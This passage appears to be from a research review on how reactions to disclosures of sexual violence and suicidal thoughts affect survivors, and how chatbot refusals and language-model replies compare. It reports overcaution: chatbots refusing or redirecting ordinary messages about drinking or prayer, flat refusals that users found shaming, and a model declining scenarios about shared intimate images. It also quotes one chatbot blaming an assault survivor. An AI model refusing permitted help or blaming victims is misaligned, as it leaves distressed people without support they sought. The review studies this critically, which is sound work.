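DePrince, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied reporting to the police in *Social Reactions and Women's Decisions to Report Sexual Assault to Law Enforcement*. They analysed data from 213 of the 228 women whom DePrince's group had asked separately about each type of recipient. All 213 had told a community provider, such as a counsellor, nurse or victim advocate, about an assault in the past year. By the first interview, on average five months after the assault, 56% had also reported it to the police.

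The researchers tested each kind of reaction while controlling for the other kinds, the woman's sexual orientation, her level of fear and whether the assault had involved sexual coercion. The table lists the five reactions with a statistically significant link to reporting. To make the odds ratios easier to read, the last column shows the share of women expected to have reported in a group that scored one point higher on that reaction (on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 4) than a hypothetical group in which half had reported.

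| Reaction | From whom | Odds ratio | Share who reported, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible aid | Friends and family | 1.88 | 65% |
| Treating her differently | Friends and family | 2.73 | 73% |
| Distraction | Friends and family | 0.45 | 31% |
| Tangible aid | Community providers | 3.83 | 79% |
| Emotional support | Community providers | 0.45 | 31% |

Practical help had the most consistent link with reporting, partly because the questionnaire counts helping a woman get to the police as tangible aid. The result for distraction fits the idea that a survivor who is told to "stop thinking about it" is less likely to act. But reporting could also change how friends respond, since they are less likely to tell a woman to forget an assault while detectives are still calling her about it.

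Surprisingly, women whose friends and relatives had pulled away from them or treated them as damaged were more likely to have reported. (The paper's abstract states the reverse, but its detailed results and discussion agree on the direction given here.) DePrince and colleagues suggest that the women reported first, and that friends then withdrew from someone caught up in a long and stressful case. Also surprisingly, women who received more emotional support from providers were less likely to have reported. The researchers suggest that once a woman has reported, providers focus on urgent practical matters and have less time for her feelings.

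The result for emotional support also depends on holding practical help constant. This means comparing women who received similar practical help but different amounts of emotional support, which is unusual because providers who gave more of one usually gave more of the other (the two scales correlated at 0.69). The result therefore doesn't show that a provider who listens well puts women off going to the police.

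Only one part of the study measured reactions before the decision to report. Of the 91 women who had not reported by the first interview, nine did so during the next nine months. Women who had received more tangible aid from community providers were more likely to report, while tangible aid from friends and family made no detectable difference. Nine reports are weak evidence for any conclusion, but because the aid came first, the reports can't have prompted it.

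Neither blame from providers nor blame from friends and family was clearly linked to reporting. But every woman in the study had already reached a formal service, so the study would not include anyone who stopped seeking help after a friend responded cruelly. DePrince and colleagues cite interviews by Sit (2015) in which a third of survivors said that a bad response from a friend or relative had discouraged them from reporting or seeking more support. Reporting is also not always the right outcome, and the researchers stress that only the woman herself can decide whether it is in her interest.

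### An experiment with a scripted psychologist

Unlike these researchers, Catton, Dorahy and Yogeeswaran (2023) controlled what the survivors heard. Their experiment, in *Disclosure of Sexual Victimization*, tested whether dismissive replies lead to silence by causing shame, the painful sense that one is flawed in the eyes of others. A reply that dismisses someone's feelings implies that she was wrong to have them or to mention them. If that makes her ashamed, she may hide the experience from then on, or retell it in a form that other people will accept. This would help explain the self-blame route that Ahrens described.

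The participants were 142 psychology students in New Zealand, three-quarters of them women. Each typed a paragraph about something they had done that made them feel ashamed. For ethical reasons, the study did not ask them to disclose sexual violence, and the instructions told them to choose a moderately distressing event rather than a traumatic one. They believed a clinical psychologist was waiting to read the paragraph, but a computer showed a waiting screen for 30 seconds and then gave one of three scripted responses: a validating reply, an invalidating reply that treated their distress as out of proportion to the event, or an error message saying no feedback had arrived in time.

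The students then rated how ashamed they felt at that moment. Those who had received a reply also rated how dismissive of their emotions it felt. After learning that they would disclose again, the students could edit their story or leave it as it was, and could send it to the same psychologist or a different one. Everyone received a validating reply at the end.

Shame did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.09). In a direct comparison of the two kinds of reply, students reported more shame after invalidation, but the effect was small (r = 0.22). If we picked one student at random from each of these two groups, the invalidated student would report more shame about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

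The experiment may have understated the effect. To protect students who reported a trauma-related diagnosis, the researchers kept them out of the invalidation group, so assignment was not entirely random. If those students were more prone to shame, excluding them would have lowered that group's average shame. Catton and colleagues point out that invalidated people may also be less willing to admit to shame. They cite an earlier experiment in which people whose disclosure was validated reported more distress the next day than people whose disclosure was challenged, perhaps because validation made them more open.

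How invalidated students felt predicted their shame much better than the wording of the reply did. The correlation was 0.59, and the type of reply added little once the researchers controlled for perceived invalidation. Some students felt dismissed by the reply meant to validate them. It was short and general, and they may have expected a psychologist to respond more specifically to their story. Students also felt more dismissed when a reply didn't seem typical of a psychologist.

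However, the correlation of 0.59 is not experimental evidence, because the computer assigned only the replies, not how students perceived them. Students rated their shame and the reply within minutes of each other, so someone already ashamed of the event may have read a neutral sentence as a rebuke.

The replies had no detectable effect on how many students switched to another psychologist (p = 0.14) or edited their story (p = 0.36). Seven of the 48 students who had received the invalidating reply edited their story (about 15%), as did seven of the other 94 (about 7%). Chance could easily produce that difference in a study this small, and a COVID-19 lockdown had ended recruitment early.

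Few students edited their stories, but the edits they made are suggestive. Students who received an invalidating response tended to add reasons why their feelings were justified, while those who received a validating one tended to add context or emotion. Students who edited had reported more shame than those who didn't, whichever response they had received.

We can learn little about silence from the lack of a difference, because every student had to disclose a second time and could choose only what to say and to whom. Catton and colleagues suspect that some would have avoided disclosing again if they could. They mention another experiment in which people who received invalidating feedback were the least willing to take part in further research, with 80% declining. Declining another study is very different from giving up on help, but it is closer to silence than any option the students required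 to disclose twice had.

The experiment's format is unusually close to a conversation with a chatbot. A person types something painful to a reader they can't see, waits, and receives automated text. The error message resembles what a user sees when a safety filter blocks a reply, though the article reports no separate comparison of shame in the group that received it. But the students believed that a trained person had judged them, which may make a dismissive reply hurt more. A chatbot user can also close the window and tell nobody, which the students could not do.

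### What happens after people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm?

People who disclose suicidal thoughts face different risks from those survivors of violence face. For example, a friend may call an ambulance against their will. Research on what they do after a bad reaction relies mainly on their own accounts. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a 2026 study meant to inform automated tools for planning how to stay safe in a crisis, participants said past bad experiences were a main influence on whether they would reach out again. Some had been teased or told they were making it up. Others had had their suicidal thoughts revealed without their consent. These experiences left them reluctant to ask for help again and more interested in managing their symptoms alone.

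Participants with supportive friends or relatives described that support as protective. Past experiences affected people's later behaviour in different ways, as they do among survivors of violence. Wanting to manage alone could lead someone to use a chatbot, so some people who disclose to one may already have had bad reactions from humans. This is an inference, because the participants were describing their dealings with other people.

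*How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*, published in 2025, reports interviews with 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 who had harmed themselves. Many described adults who had dismissed or invalidated what they disclosed. Some of the women harmed themselves in response to reactions they perceived as negative, which suggests that silence is not the only possible consequence. Self-harm could also be a way of getting help. A person who stops talking about self-harm after a dismissive reply may therefore still be in danger.

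People also keep suicidal thoughts to themselves for reasons unrelated to an earlier bad reaction. *Non-disclosing youth*, a 2022 survey of about 510 young people, asked why they would or would not tell a mental health professional. Among the reasons for not telling, 26% worried that the professional would not keep the information confidential, and 16% thought the suicidal thoughts would eventually go away. Only 10% gave an earlier helpful conversation with a professional as a reason for telling one, while 21% had told one because someone they knew told them to. The 10% probably understates how much such conversations help, because only people who have had one can give it as a reason.

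Severe distress may itself make people avoid help. *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure?*, a 2015 study, describes this pattern among young people who self-injure as "help negation". If the most distressed people get the worst reactions and would have avoided help anyway, comparing them with people who got good reactions will make it look as if the bad reactions stopped them from seeking help.

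The way a person discloses can also shape the reaction. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* gives the example of someone who says only that they wish they could go to sleep and never wake up. A listener may take this less seriously and say little, which the person may find unhelpful. The study relied on participants' memories of disclosures that could have happened many years earlier, and its authors call for research on people's immediate reactions to disclosing.

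People who disclose may still leave out the most dangerous part. *Initial Suicide‐Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation* allowed for this when classifying people's first disclosures. It placed anyone who had mentioned only suicidal thoughts in the "ideation" group, even if they had concealed a plan or an attempt. A dismissive reply could similarly lead a person to keep asking for help but say less about why they need it. In a study that recorded only whether people disclosed again, this would look like a good outcome.

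## Does a refusal from an AI act like a negative reaction from a person?

Like friends, chatbots sometimes change the subject after a disclosure. We can infer that their replies do similar harm only if we assume that a survivor takes the reply as a response to her rather than as a fault in a program, that it makes her feel dismissed as a person's words would, and that this feeling has similar later effects on her symptoms or on whether she tells anyone else. Interviews with chatbot users support the first two assumptions for some people, but none of the research below tests the third.

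### When the listeners are people online

For survivors, disclosing to an AI is most like disclosing to people online. Survivors who disclose online type instead of speaking, often to strangers. They also don't have to watch anyone cry or look disgusted, as Helgadóttir, Jónsdóttir and colleagues (2026) point out in *“Reclaiming the Narrative” of Sexual Violence Disclosures on Social Media*.

For *Online and Offline Disclosures of Unwanted Sexual Experiences*, researchers surveyed 369 people, most of them young women, whom they found through support forums, social media pages and a university. They excluded anyone who had recently had suicidal thoughts. The most useful comparison comes from 65 people who had disclosed both online and in person. The table gives their average scores, with reactions on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always) and feelings on a scale from 1 to 5. (The questionnaire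 numbered the reaction answers from 1 to 5, but averages below 1 imply that the researchers rescaled them.)

| What the 65 people reported | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Turning against | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Unsupportive acknowledgement | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Positive reactions | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| Positive feelings about the disclosure | 2.34 | 2.14 |
| Negative feelings about the disclosure | 2.45 | 2.84 |

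All the differences except the one in positive reactions were statistically significant. These survivors had met less hostility and less clumsy support online, and they felt better about having disclosed there. (One sentence in the paper reverses the result for feelings, but its table and discussion agree on the direction given here.)

The advantage may partly reflect who took part. A survivor who is attacked on a support forum will probably leave it and so miss a study invitation posted there. The researchers also found no significant difference between the reactions received by 29 people who had disclosed only online and those received by people who had disclosed only in person.

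Bad reactions could be rarer online but hurt just as much. Among the 65 people who had disclosed both online and in person, unsupportive reactions correlated with negative feelings about the disclosure at 0.47 online and 0.40 in person. Among people who had disclosed in only one setting, the correlation was lower online (0.34) than in person (0.54), though 29 people are too few to establish a difference. The researchers suggest that reactions in person hurt more because they tend to come from someone close. Dismissive text can apparently accompany bad feelings even when no one else is physically present, but these are feelings about the disclosure, not symptoms of PTSD.

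People who disclose online may also be more ashamed to begin with. People who had disclosed both online and in person rated shame as a reason for their initial silence at 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.14 for those who had disclosed only in person. If chatbots attract similarly ashamed people, a reply implying that the user has said something improper would reach those most likely to believe it.

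The researchers suggest that one reason survivors have better experiences online is that they can watch how a forum treats other people before posting anything themselves. This doesn't apply to chatbots, because a user can't see other people's conversations and learns how the chatbot will respond to her disclosure only by making it.

Survivors also want different things in the two settings. For *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences*, Mayer, Peterson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 51 American survivors. Seventeen had disclosed both in person and online through the #MeToo movement, 20 only in person, and 14 not at all. In person, they wanted listeners to acknowledge what had happened, support whatever they decided to do, and tell them it wasn't their fault. They did not want pity, strong emotional reactions or advice they hadn't asked for. One woman recalled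 a friend telling her that her experience was technically rape, before she was ready to accept that.

Online, the survivors wanted private messages of support and did not welcome judgment or probing questions. They welcomed replies from people who had been through something similar, but in person, some felt that a listener who answered with her own story drew attention away from them.

A chatbot conversation is more like a private message than a public post. A chatbot can also stay calm, and one woman said the most helpful reactions had been "the most matter of fact ones". But a chatbot has no assault of its own to recount, so it can't honestly offer the solidarity that survivors valued online. Mayer and colleagues mixed answers about real disclosures with answers about imagined ones, and they asked what people wanted, not what had helped them recover. The interviews ended in February 2022,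 before ChatGPT was released.

Helgadóttir and colleagues interviewed 12 Icelanders, nine women and three men, who had disclosed on social media. All had received validating responses that they felt had helped their recovery. Many had also met disbelief, rejection or gossip, which they felt had set it back, and the men often met scepticism based on ideas about masculinity. The survivors knew that people had written these responses, and often that others could read them, whereas a chatbot's reply is neither written by a person nor visible to other people.

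### How many survivors confide in chatbots?

At least one in four survivors may be using chatbots to process what happened to them. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), an article for the survivor support organisation Our Wave, attributes this figure to a nationwide survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault. The figure is hard to check because the article doesn't name the survey. The article also doesn't make clear whether the one in four refers to the survivors or to everyone who answered.

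Both numbers match those in *Bridging the Gaps* (2026), a needs assessment from the National Sexual Violence Resource Center. Two Temple University researchers surveyed the public for the center in 2025, and one of them, Laura Sinko, is also Our Wave's director of research. The chatbot figure therefore probably comes from the same survey, but the published assessment does not include it.

If the figure refers to survivors, it represents at least about 65 people. The researchers recruited respondents through online research platforms and social media, so these survivors were probably more likely than others to use chatbots. NSVRC also cautions that the survey was too small to give a comprehensive overview. Still, one in four is not surprising, since *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys in which 24% to 47% of adults had used chatbots for that purpose.

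Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports a separate survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, 27% of whom had experienced an online sexual interaction. Of those, 15% (about 40 of every 1,000 children surveyed) had confided in a chatbot or asked one for guidance afterwards, compared with 7% of those who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online. Not every online sexual interaction is violence, but nearly half of the children who told nobody said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged.

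Survivors gave similar reasons in the NSVRC survey, where 52% named stigma or shame as a barrier to getting help, 51% named fear of disclosing, and 46% named cost. Respondents most wanted digital services to be anonymous and available at any hour. A chatbot can appear to meet all these needs, but Holden warns that lawyers may be able to obtain the conversations in a court case.

### How users describe being refused

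The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from people who use language models for mental health support, not from survivors of violence in particular. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. In the survey, users and professionals also rated written scenarios that the researchers had based on news reports and Reddit posts. The seven-point scale ran from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. Across both groups, ratings averaged 3.49 for effects in the first minutes or hours and 4.07 for effects over days, weeks or longer.

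Respondents expected refusals to be slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral later. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were mostly negative because people post about bad experiences more than good ones. More typical refusals might have scored higher.

The gap between users and professionals could easily be due to chance. The researchers reported only descriptive statistics, but if each person counts as one observation, the difference of 0.43 points has a standard error of about 0.5. The long-term ratings are also predictions about how a refusal would affect the person in a scenario, so they can't show that anyone's distress faded.

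Tang and colleagues define refusal more broadly than most technical work does. They include any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user could expect in context. This covers redirections, which a simple count of "I can't help with that" would miss. It also makes some disappointment part of the definition, since a reply that declines but leaves the user satisfied may not count as a refusal.

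The researchers used the interviews to divide a refusal into five phases, beginning with the expectations people bring to it. One user came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing other people's stories. Another, who managed a disability, used chatbots partly to save her energy for the people in her life. A third saw the model as a tool, but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an argument online. The professionals worried about such expectations because chatbots don't have a settled role like the one therapists have established over decades of practice.

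In the second phase, the system treats a message as risky, sometimes wrongly. One man said a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the chatbot told him that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side, and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user was asking about prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses for her. The professionals said a clinician would first ask what the person was looking for.

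The third phase is the wording. One woman felt shame when a chatbot said it couldn't talk about something or called it inappropriate, and she said that many users experience flat refusals as "shaming and blaming". She still preferred them to redirections, because a flat refusal at least told her that something she had written had triggered the system. She said redirections might feel gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to spot the stock phrases inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She called these redirections "camouflaged" and felt that they spoiled the voice she relied on for support.

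Her preference suggests that a softer refusal is not always kinder. But she is one experienced user, and a survivor writing to a chatbot for the first time might well prefer a softer refusal.

Users reacted differently to referrals, the fourth phase, depending on what help they could reach. One man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him there. The woman with a disability was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and because a call can bring the police to someone's door. She also found suggestions to take a walk outside insensitive. The man the chatbot had told to see a doctor said it was "infantilizing" him, because he already knew that.

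The professionals generally favoured referral. They thought a model was too unpredictable to handle a crisis. However, one said that giving people only a crisis number could make them feel that the AI was hanging up on them.

In the fifth phase, what users did next varied as much. The man near the hospital had been angry and sad when ChatGPT refused him, and felt he was losing a friend, but looking back, he wished he had listened earlier. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but added, "I still felt like nobody could help me." The woman who had asked about prayer switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave her some guidance. One professional said that her clients also get upset when she has to intervene over a suicidal intention, and may threaten never to tell her anything again. She can work to repair the relationship afterwards, but she doubted that an AI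 could.

Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start and to ask what someone meant before refusing. They also wanted a choice of resources and some follow-up. The researchers partly prompted these wishes by showing interviewees six design ideas drawn from the survey.

The six volunteers' accounts show that some users take a refusal personally even when they know a machine produced it, but a sample of six volunteers can't show how often refusals hurt people. The refusals they described were about topics such as alcohol, prayer and an online quarrel, and Tang and colleagues identify none of them as a response to a disclosure of sexual or partner violence.

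### A proposed name for the harm

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules abruptly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially without a transition or a guided close. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than from the problem that led the person to the chatbot. Ni and Yang compare it to the side effects of medical treatment.

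Ni and Yang's explanation draws on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe infants' bonds with their caregivers. Someone who confides in a chatbot may come to trust it and feel safe with it. If it then breaks off, they may feel abandoned, particularly if others have rejected them before. In psychotherapy, ending treatment suddenly without a transition counts as abandonment and is unethical. Ni and Yang expect an abrupt refusal from a chatbot to cause similar confusion, shame or helplessness, and think it could put people off seeking help from humans as well as from AI.

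Ni and Yang present this as a viewpoint and have not measured the harm. Their main example is an anonymised post on the social media platform RedNote by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted. They also propose a protocol for gentler refusals, which they call a design hypothesis.

If the theory is right that the harm comes from breaking a bond, a refusal should hurt much less in reply to someone's first message to a chatbot than after months of conversation. Survivors who ask one question of a chatbot they barely know might then be largely unaffected. This prediction could turn out wrong, though, because shame doesn't obviously need a bond and even a stranger can make someone ashamed.

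This harm would also be hard to detect by comparing users who received a refusal with users who did not. Safety systems respond to signs of distress, so users who received a refusal would probably be more distressed afterwards even if the refusal had no effect. Studies of human reactions have the same problem.

### Which refusals resemble which reactions?

To make the comparison more specific, the table pairs each negative reaction in the SRQ with the model behaviour it most resembles. It also includes the absence of practical help, which Ahrens's interviewees described. The pairings are inferences. The last column shows whether any of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed described the model's behaviour in similar terms.

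| Reaction from a person | Similar behaviour from a model | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Moving to another topic without saying why | Some: one user found such replies "distancing" |
| Control | Insisting on one service whatever the person wants | Indirect: one user feared that a crisis line could lead to a police visit |
| Treating her differently | Switching suddenly from a warm tone to an impersonal one | Some: one user felt he was losing a friend |
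| Blame | Telling her that her message is inappropriate or breaks a policy | Some: one user felt shame |
| Infantilising | Giving an adult obvious advice | Some: one user felt infantilised |
| Disbelief | Treating an honest message as a trick or a danger | Indirect: users felt insulted or watched, but none described a model doubting an assault |
| Egocentric reactions | Dwelling on the model's own limits | Some evidence against: two users favoured wording of this kind |
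| No practical help | Flat refusal or a filter error | Some: one user felt that nobody could help |

"Some" here means one or two people described a feeling. There is no evidence for any of the pairings that the model's behaviour leads to PTSD symptoms or makes people stay silent later.

Blame seems the most convincing match, because a refusal can be worded as an accusation. If a policy notice calls a rape survivor's message a violation, she is being accused of misconduct, whatever the developer meant. Being treated differently is also a close match. Survivors often describe people who grew distant once they knew about the assault, and a chatbot that was friendly until the disclosure and formal after it would follow the same pattern.

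A refusal is less like distraction. A friend who tells a survivor to stop thinking about the assault encourages her to avoid painful feelings, which is how Dworkin explains the harm. A chatbot that declines to discuss the assault has not told her to stop thinking about it, and she may continue to do so or talk to someone else. The refusal would work like distraction only if it led her to avoid the subject altogether.

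Egocentric reactions have hardly any equivalent in AI refusals. When a friend breaks down, the survivor has to look after the friend, whereas a chatbot's remarks about its limits don't require her to comfort anyone. One user of the companion app Replika liked its apology that it was "still learning" to talk about a topic, because this didn't suggest that she was at fault. Someone who scored chatbot replies on the egocentric scale might therefore count a helpful feature as harmful.

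### Why a machine's refusal might matter less

If a survivor discloses to her sister and her sister blames her, she learns that her sister is not safe to confide in, and she may reasonably expect the same of other relatives. A chatbot isn't part of her family or her circle of friends, so its refusal is poor evidence of what any of them think. It also can't gossip about her or shun her.

A chatbot is also much easier to replace than, say, a survivor's mother. The user who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini didn't have to explain herself to anyone. This should weaken any effect a refusal has on re-disclosure. But a survivor has to believe another chatbot would answer differently to try one, and Ahrens's interviewee Rita gave up on counsellors because of what a church and the police had said. Someone in Rita's position may not try a second chatbot.

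Low expectations could also protect people, since someone who expects a chatbot to be impersonal is less likely to be disappointed when it is. In *From needs assessment to usability testing*, an evaluation of AinoAid, a chatbot for victims of domestic violence, researchers interviewed survivors about what they would want from such a service. Few had used a chatbot, and those who had mostly described it as automated and impersonal. Most would rather have talked to a person, although they thought a chatbot could be useful for finding out where to get help.

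Knowing that a refusal comes from a program following its rules probably protects people less as chatbots become more conversational. The users in Tang and colleagues' study had formed their expectations through long and often warm exchanges with language models, and some felt betrayed even though they knew the program was following its rules.

The experiment by Catton and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because the students thought a psychologist had read their stories. A version in which half the students knew the reply was automatic would show how much of the effect depends on believing that a person has judged them.

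### Why it might matter as much, or more

Some survivors turn to chatbots because they expect no judgment. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, a Finnish woman said she had called a family counselling clinic and a church deaconess, and both told her she should try to get along with her partner. "The bot would never respond like that," she said. Participants in *Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors* also expected AI chatbots to be neutral and unbiased.

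If an unexpected dismissal hurts more, as Orchowski and Gidycz suggested, a chatbot's refusal could be especially painful for a survivor who chose it as the one listener she expected not to dismiss her. It would hurt the AinoAid interviewees less, since they expected little. So the effect of a refusal may depend more on what the survivor expected than on whether it came from a human or a machine. Researchers could test this by asking survivors about their expectations before the conversation starts.

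People may also treat a chatbot as an expert. One user in Tang and colleagues' study reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. This matters because many survivors are unsure whether what happened to them counts as an assault. In the NSVRC needs assessment, 51.6% of survivors felt their experience "wasn't serious enough" to seek help. In the *Online and Offline Disclosures* survey, 49.6% of participants reported an experience that met the researchers' description of rape, but only 27.2% said yes when the question used the word "rape."

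Holden notes that survivors may ask chatbots this question. To someone who is unsure, a refusal could look like an expert's judgment that the event was too trivial or too shameful to discuss. A participant in one of NSVRC's focus groups recalled that when she disclosed during treatment, "They said we don't talk about that here." A chatbot could produce nearly the same sentence. She would have known that the staff had made a choice, but a chatbot user may not know whether a rule, a filter or the content of her story caused the refusal.

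Some people may also disclose abuse to a chatbot before they tell anyone else. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* reports that some survivors in Britain appear to use ChatGPT as a step towards human support. Their accounts can sound fantastical, which has made it easier for people to dismiss them. If the chatbot also dismisses their accounts, survivors may never approach a person who could help.

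Other people may not get the chance to correct a bad reply. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young people in the United States, or about 8.2 million, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of them had told nobody about it. They may have discussed the problem with someone, but a friend who doesn't know about the chatbot can't tell them its answer was wrong. The survey is a reason not to assume that most users feel dismissed, however, since 91.7% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful.

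Some refusals will probably leave survivors feeling ashamed or rejected, especially refusals that imply wrongdoing. But it would be a mistake to apply the correlation of 0.35 between human reactions and PTSD symptoms to chatbots, since it probably overstates the effect even among people.

Even if a refusal affects a survivor much less than a friend's bad reaction would, it could still matter, because a developer's choice of wording reaches everyone who triggers the refusal. Ni and Yang cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users in July 2025, that came to about 1.05 million people a week. If one in a hundred of them received a dismissive reply, there would be about 10,500 such replies a week. This report has no comparable estimate for disclosures of violence. The same reach makes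 the problem easier to fix, because a developer can change the wording for all users at once, whereas friends and police officers have to be taught individually to respond better.

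## How do AI models respond to disclosures now?

In a 2016 test of four phone assistants, only Microsoft's Cortana responded to statements such as "I was raped" by referring the user to a hotline (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence*). The others offered web searches or irrelevant replies, although Siri and Google Now responded with concern to statements about suicide.

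Language models usually recognise a disclosure of violence and reply with sympathy. They are less reliable when an assault is ambiguous, and they often don't name a specific service or suggest practical next steps. When they refuse a harmful request, they tend to say that the request is wrong. The findings on disclosures may already be out of date, because they come from models released in 2025 or earlier, most of which developers have since replaced. The newest evidence, on models from early 2026, concerns harmful requests.

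### Disclosures of sexual and partner violence

Marcantonio and colleagues searched the literature in August 2025 and reviewed 40 papers on AI chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Most describe chatbots that researchers had built or planned for survivors, often to help them report an assault. Only 13 tested how general-purpose systems respond to questions about violence, and four of those asked what to do after violence has happened. In general, language models answered single questions accurately but did worse on ambiguous scenarios.

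In the test closest to a real disclosure, Ayers and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT three messages: "I was raped; can you help me?" and similar ones about being abused and about being beaten up by a husband. ChatGPT gave an evidence-based answer each time, and two of the three answers named a service such as the National Sexual Assault Hotline. The answers required a reading level between 9th and 16th grade, roughly from the start of American high school to the end of college, so they may be hard to read for someone in distress. Three messages are too few to show how often ChatGPT would have responded well.

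Zhang and colleagues (2025) described situations to ChatGPT-3.5 and asked whether each was intimate partner violence. It answered correctly about 91% of the time. It sometimes struggled with sexual assault and with rare or past incidents, which matters because many survivors disclose years later. Its replies validated the person's feelings and gave information such as definitions of abuse, but less consistently suggested next steps such as making a safety plan. In the SRQ's terms, they were stronger on emotional support than on tangible aid.

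Models also differ in tone. Ricon (2025) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama five scenarios of abuse in teenage relationships, and all four recognised the abuse. In one scenario, Liam forces sex on Anna after she has told him to stop. ChatGPT stressed that it was not her fault and Claude called it a clear case of sexual assault, while Gemini advised her to contact a trusted adult immediately and mentioned legal intervention. Survivors say they dislike unsolicited advice, but this scenario ended with the question of what Anna should do, so Gemini's response was arguably more responsive, though less comforting.

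In a similar comparison, Sanz Urquijo and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT was the most empathetic, while Llama was brief and emotionally flat. AinoAid, the chatbot for victims of domestic violence, was the most accurate in context but neutral in tone. None of the three dealt adequately with privacy, even though an abusive partner may be able to read what's on a survivor's phone.

The models made their most worrying errors on assaults that didn't involve a clear "no". Vowels and Marcantonio (2025) compared GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Large and Llama 3 with experts on sexual violence. The models agreed with the experts when a character had explicitly consented or refused. When the scenario involved alcohol, later regret or going along with unwanted sex, the models often labelled it consensual, while the experts saw possible coercion or harm.

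Many survivors are unsure about these same situations. If a model tells one of them that her experience sounds consensual, it repeats what Karen's sister told her in Ahrens's study. This failure would not appear in a count of refusals, because the model did not refuse.

People make such mistakes too. Dolev-Cohen and Henry (2025) gave Israeli teachers and GPT-4 five stories, four of which described sexual abuse. Some teachers, but not GPT-4, partly blamed the victim. GPT-4 identified online grooming as abuse, but only 16.3% of the teachers did. A teenager might therefore have got a less blaming answer from the chatbot than from a teacher, at least if both were answering a question about a written story.

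That format limits what we can learn from most of these studies. Asking a model whether Anna's experience was assault tests its judgment, and a model may respond differently to someone who writes "he wouldn't stop" about herself. Marcantonio and colleagues' summaries of the language model studies cover accuracy, tone and referrals but don't give refusal rates, so they are little help in estimating how often models turn survivors away.

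Researchers came closer to a real conversation in a study published in October 2025, in which they posed as teenagers in distress. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that Brewster and colleagues held 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots, using three scenarios: self-harm, sexual assault and substance use. General-purpose models failed to refer the teenager to a suitable resource in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a particular character, did worse on all five measures, including empathy and recognising when someone needs a human professional.

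In the sexual assault scenario, one chatbot replied, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." From a friend, this would count as blame on the SRQ. But with 75 conversations across 25 chatbots and three scenarios, each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, so the results don't show whether that chatbot usually blames survivors or did so once. Brewster also cautions that the researchers had no clinicians' replies to compare with the chatbots'.

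### Blame and refusal over shared images

Models can fail by blaming a survivor or by declining to discuss what happened to her, and a test for one failure may miss the other. *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), a study by Peleg-Koriat and colleagues in the *Journal of Interpersonal Violence*, examined how models respond when someone has shared a person's intimate images without consent. The researchers looked for rape myths, false beliefs that excuse sexual offenders or blame their victims, such as the idea that a woman who sent a photograph has only herself to blame.

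According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education platform, the researchers gave ten short scenarios to GPT-4o, Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios varied in the length of the relationship, the survivor's role and how much of her body the images showed. All four models' answers placed most of the responsibility on the perpetrator, but Grok 3's agreed with rape myths the most, particularly in complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's the least. Claude 4 Sonnet often avoided answering when the images were highly revealing, which the summary attributes to strict content restrictions.

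The summary gives no percentages or test dates, so it's unclear how large these differences were. Claude's refusals also complicate the ranking. If the researchers scored blame only in the scenarios a model answered, Claude's score would leave out many of the most explicit ones, where models may be most likely to repeat myths about the survivor's own conduct. If they counted each refusal as an answer free of blame, Claude's score would be artificially good.

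This kind of restriction could work against survivors. The more an image exposes, the more a survivor may need advice on getting it taken down, but the more likely Claude 4 Sonnet would have been to decline.

### How one model responded to signs of suicide risk

The evidence on suicide risk is more detailed but covers only one model. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (July 2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data and code are public. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees, most of whom had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the previous year.

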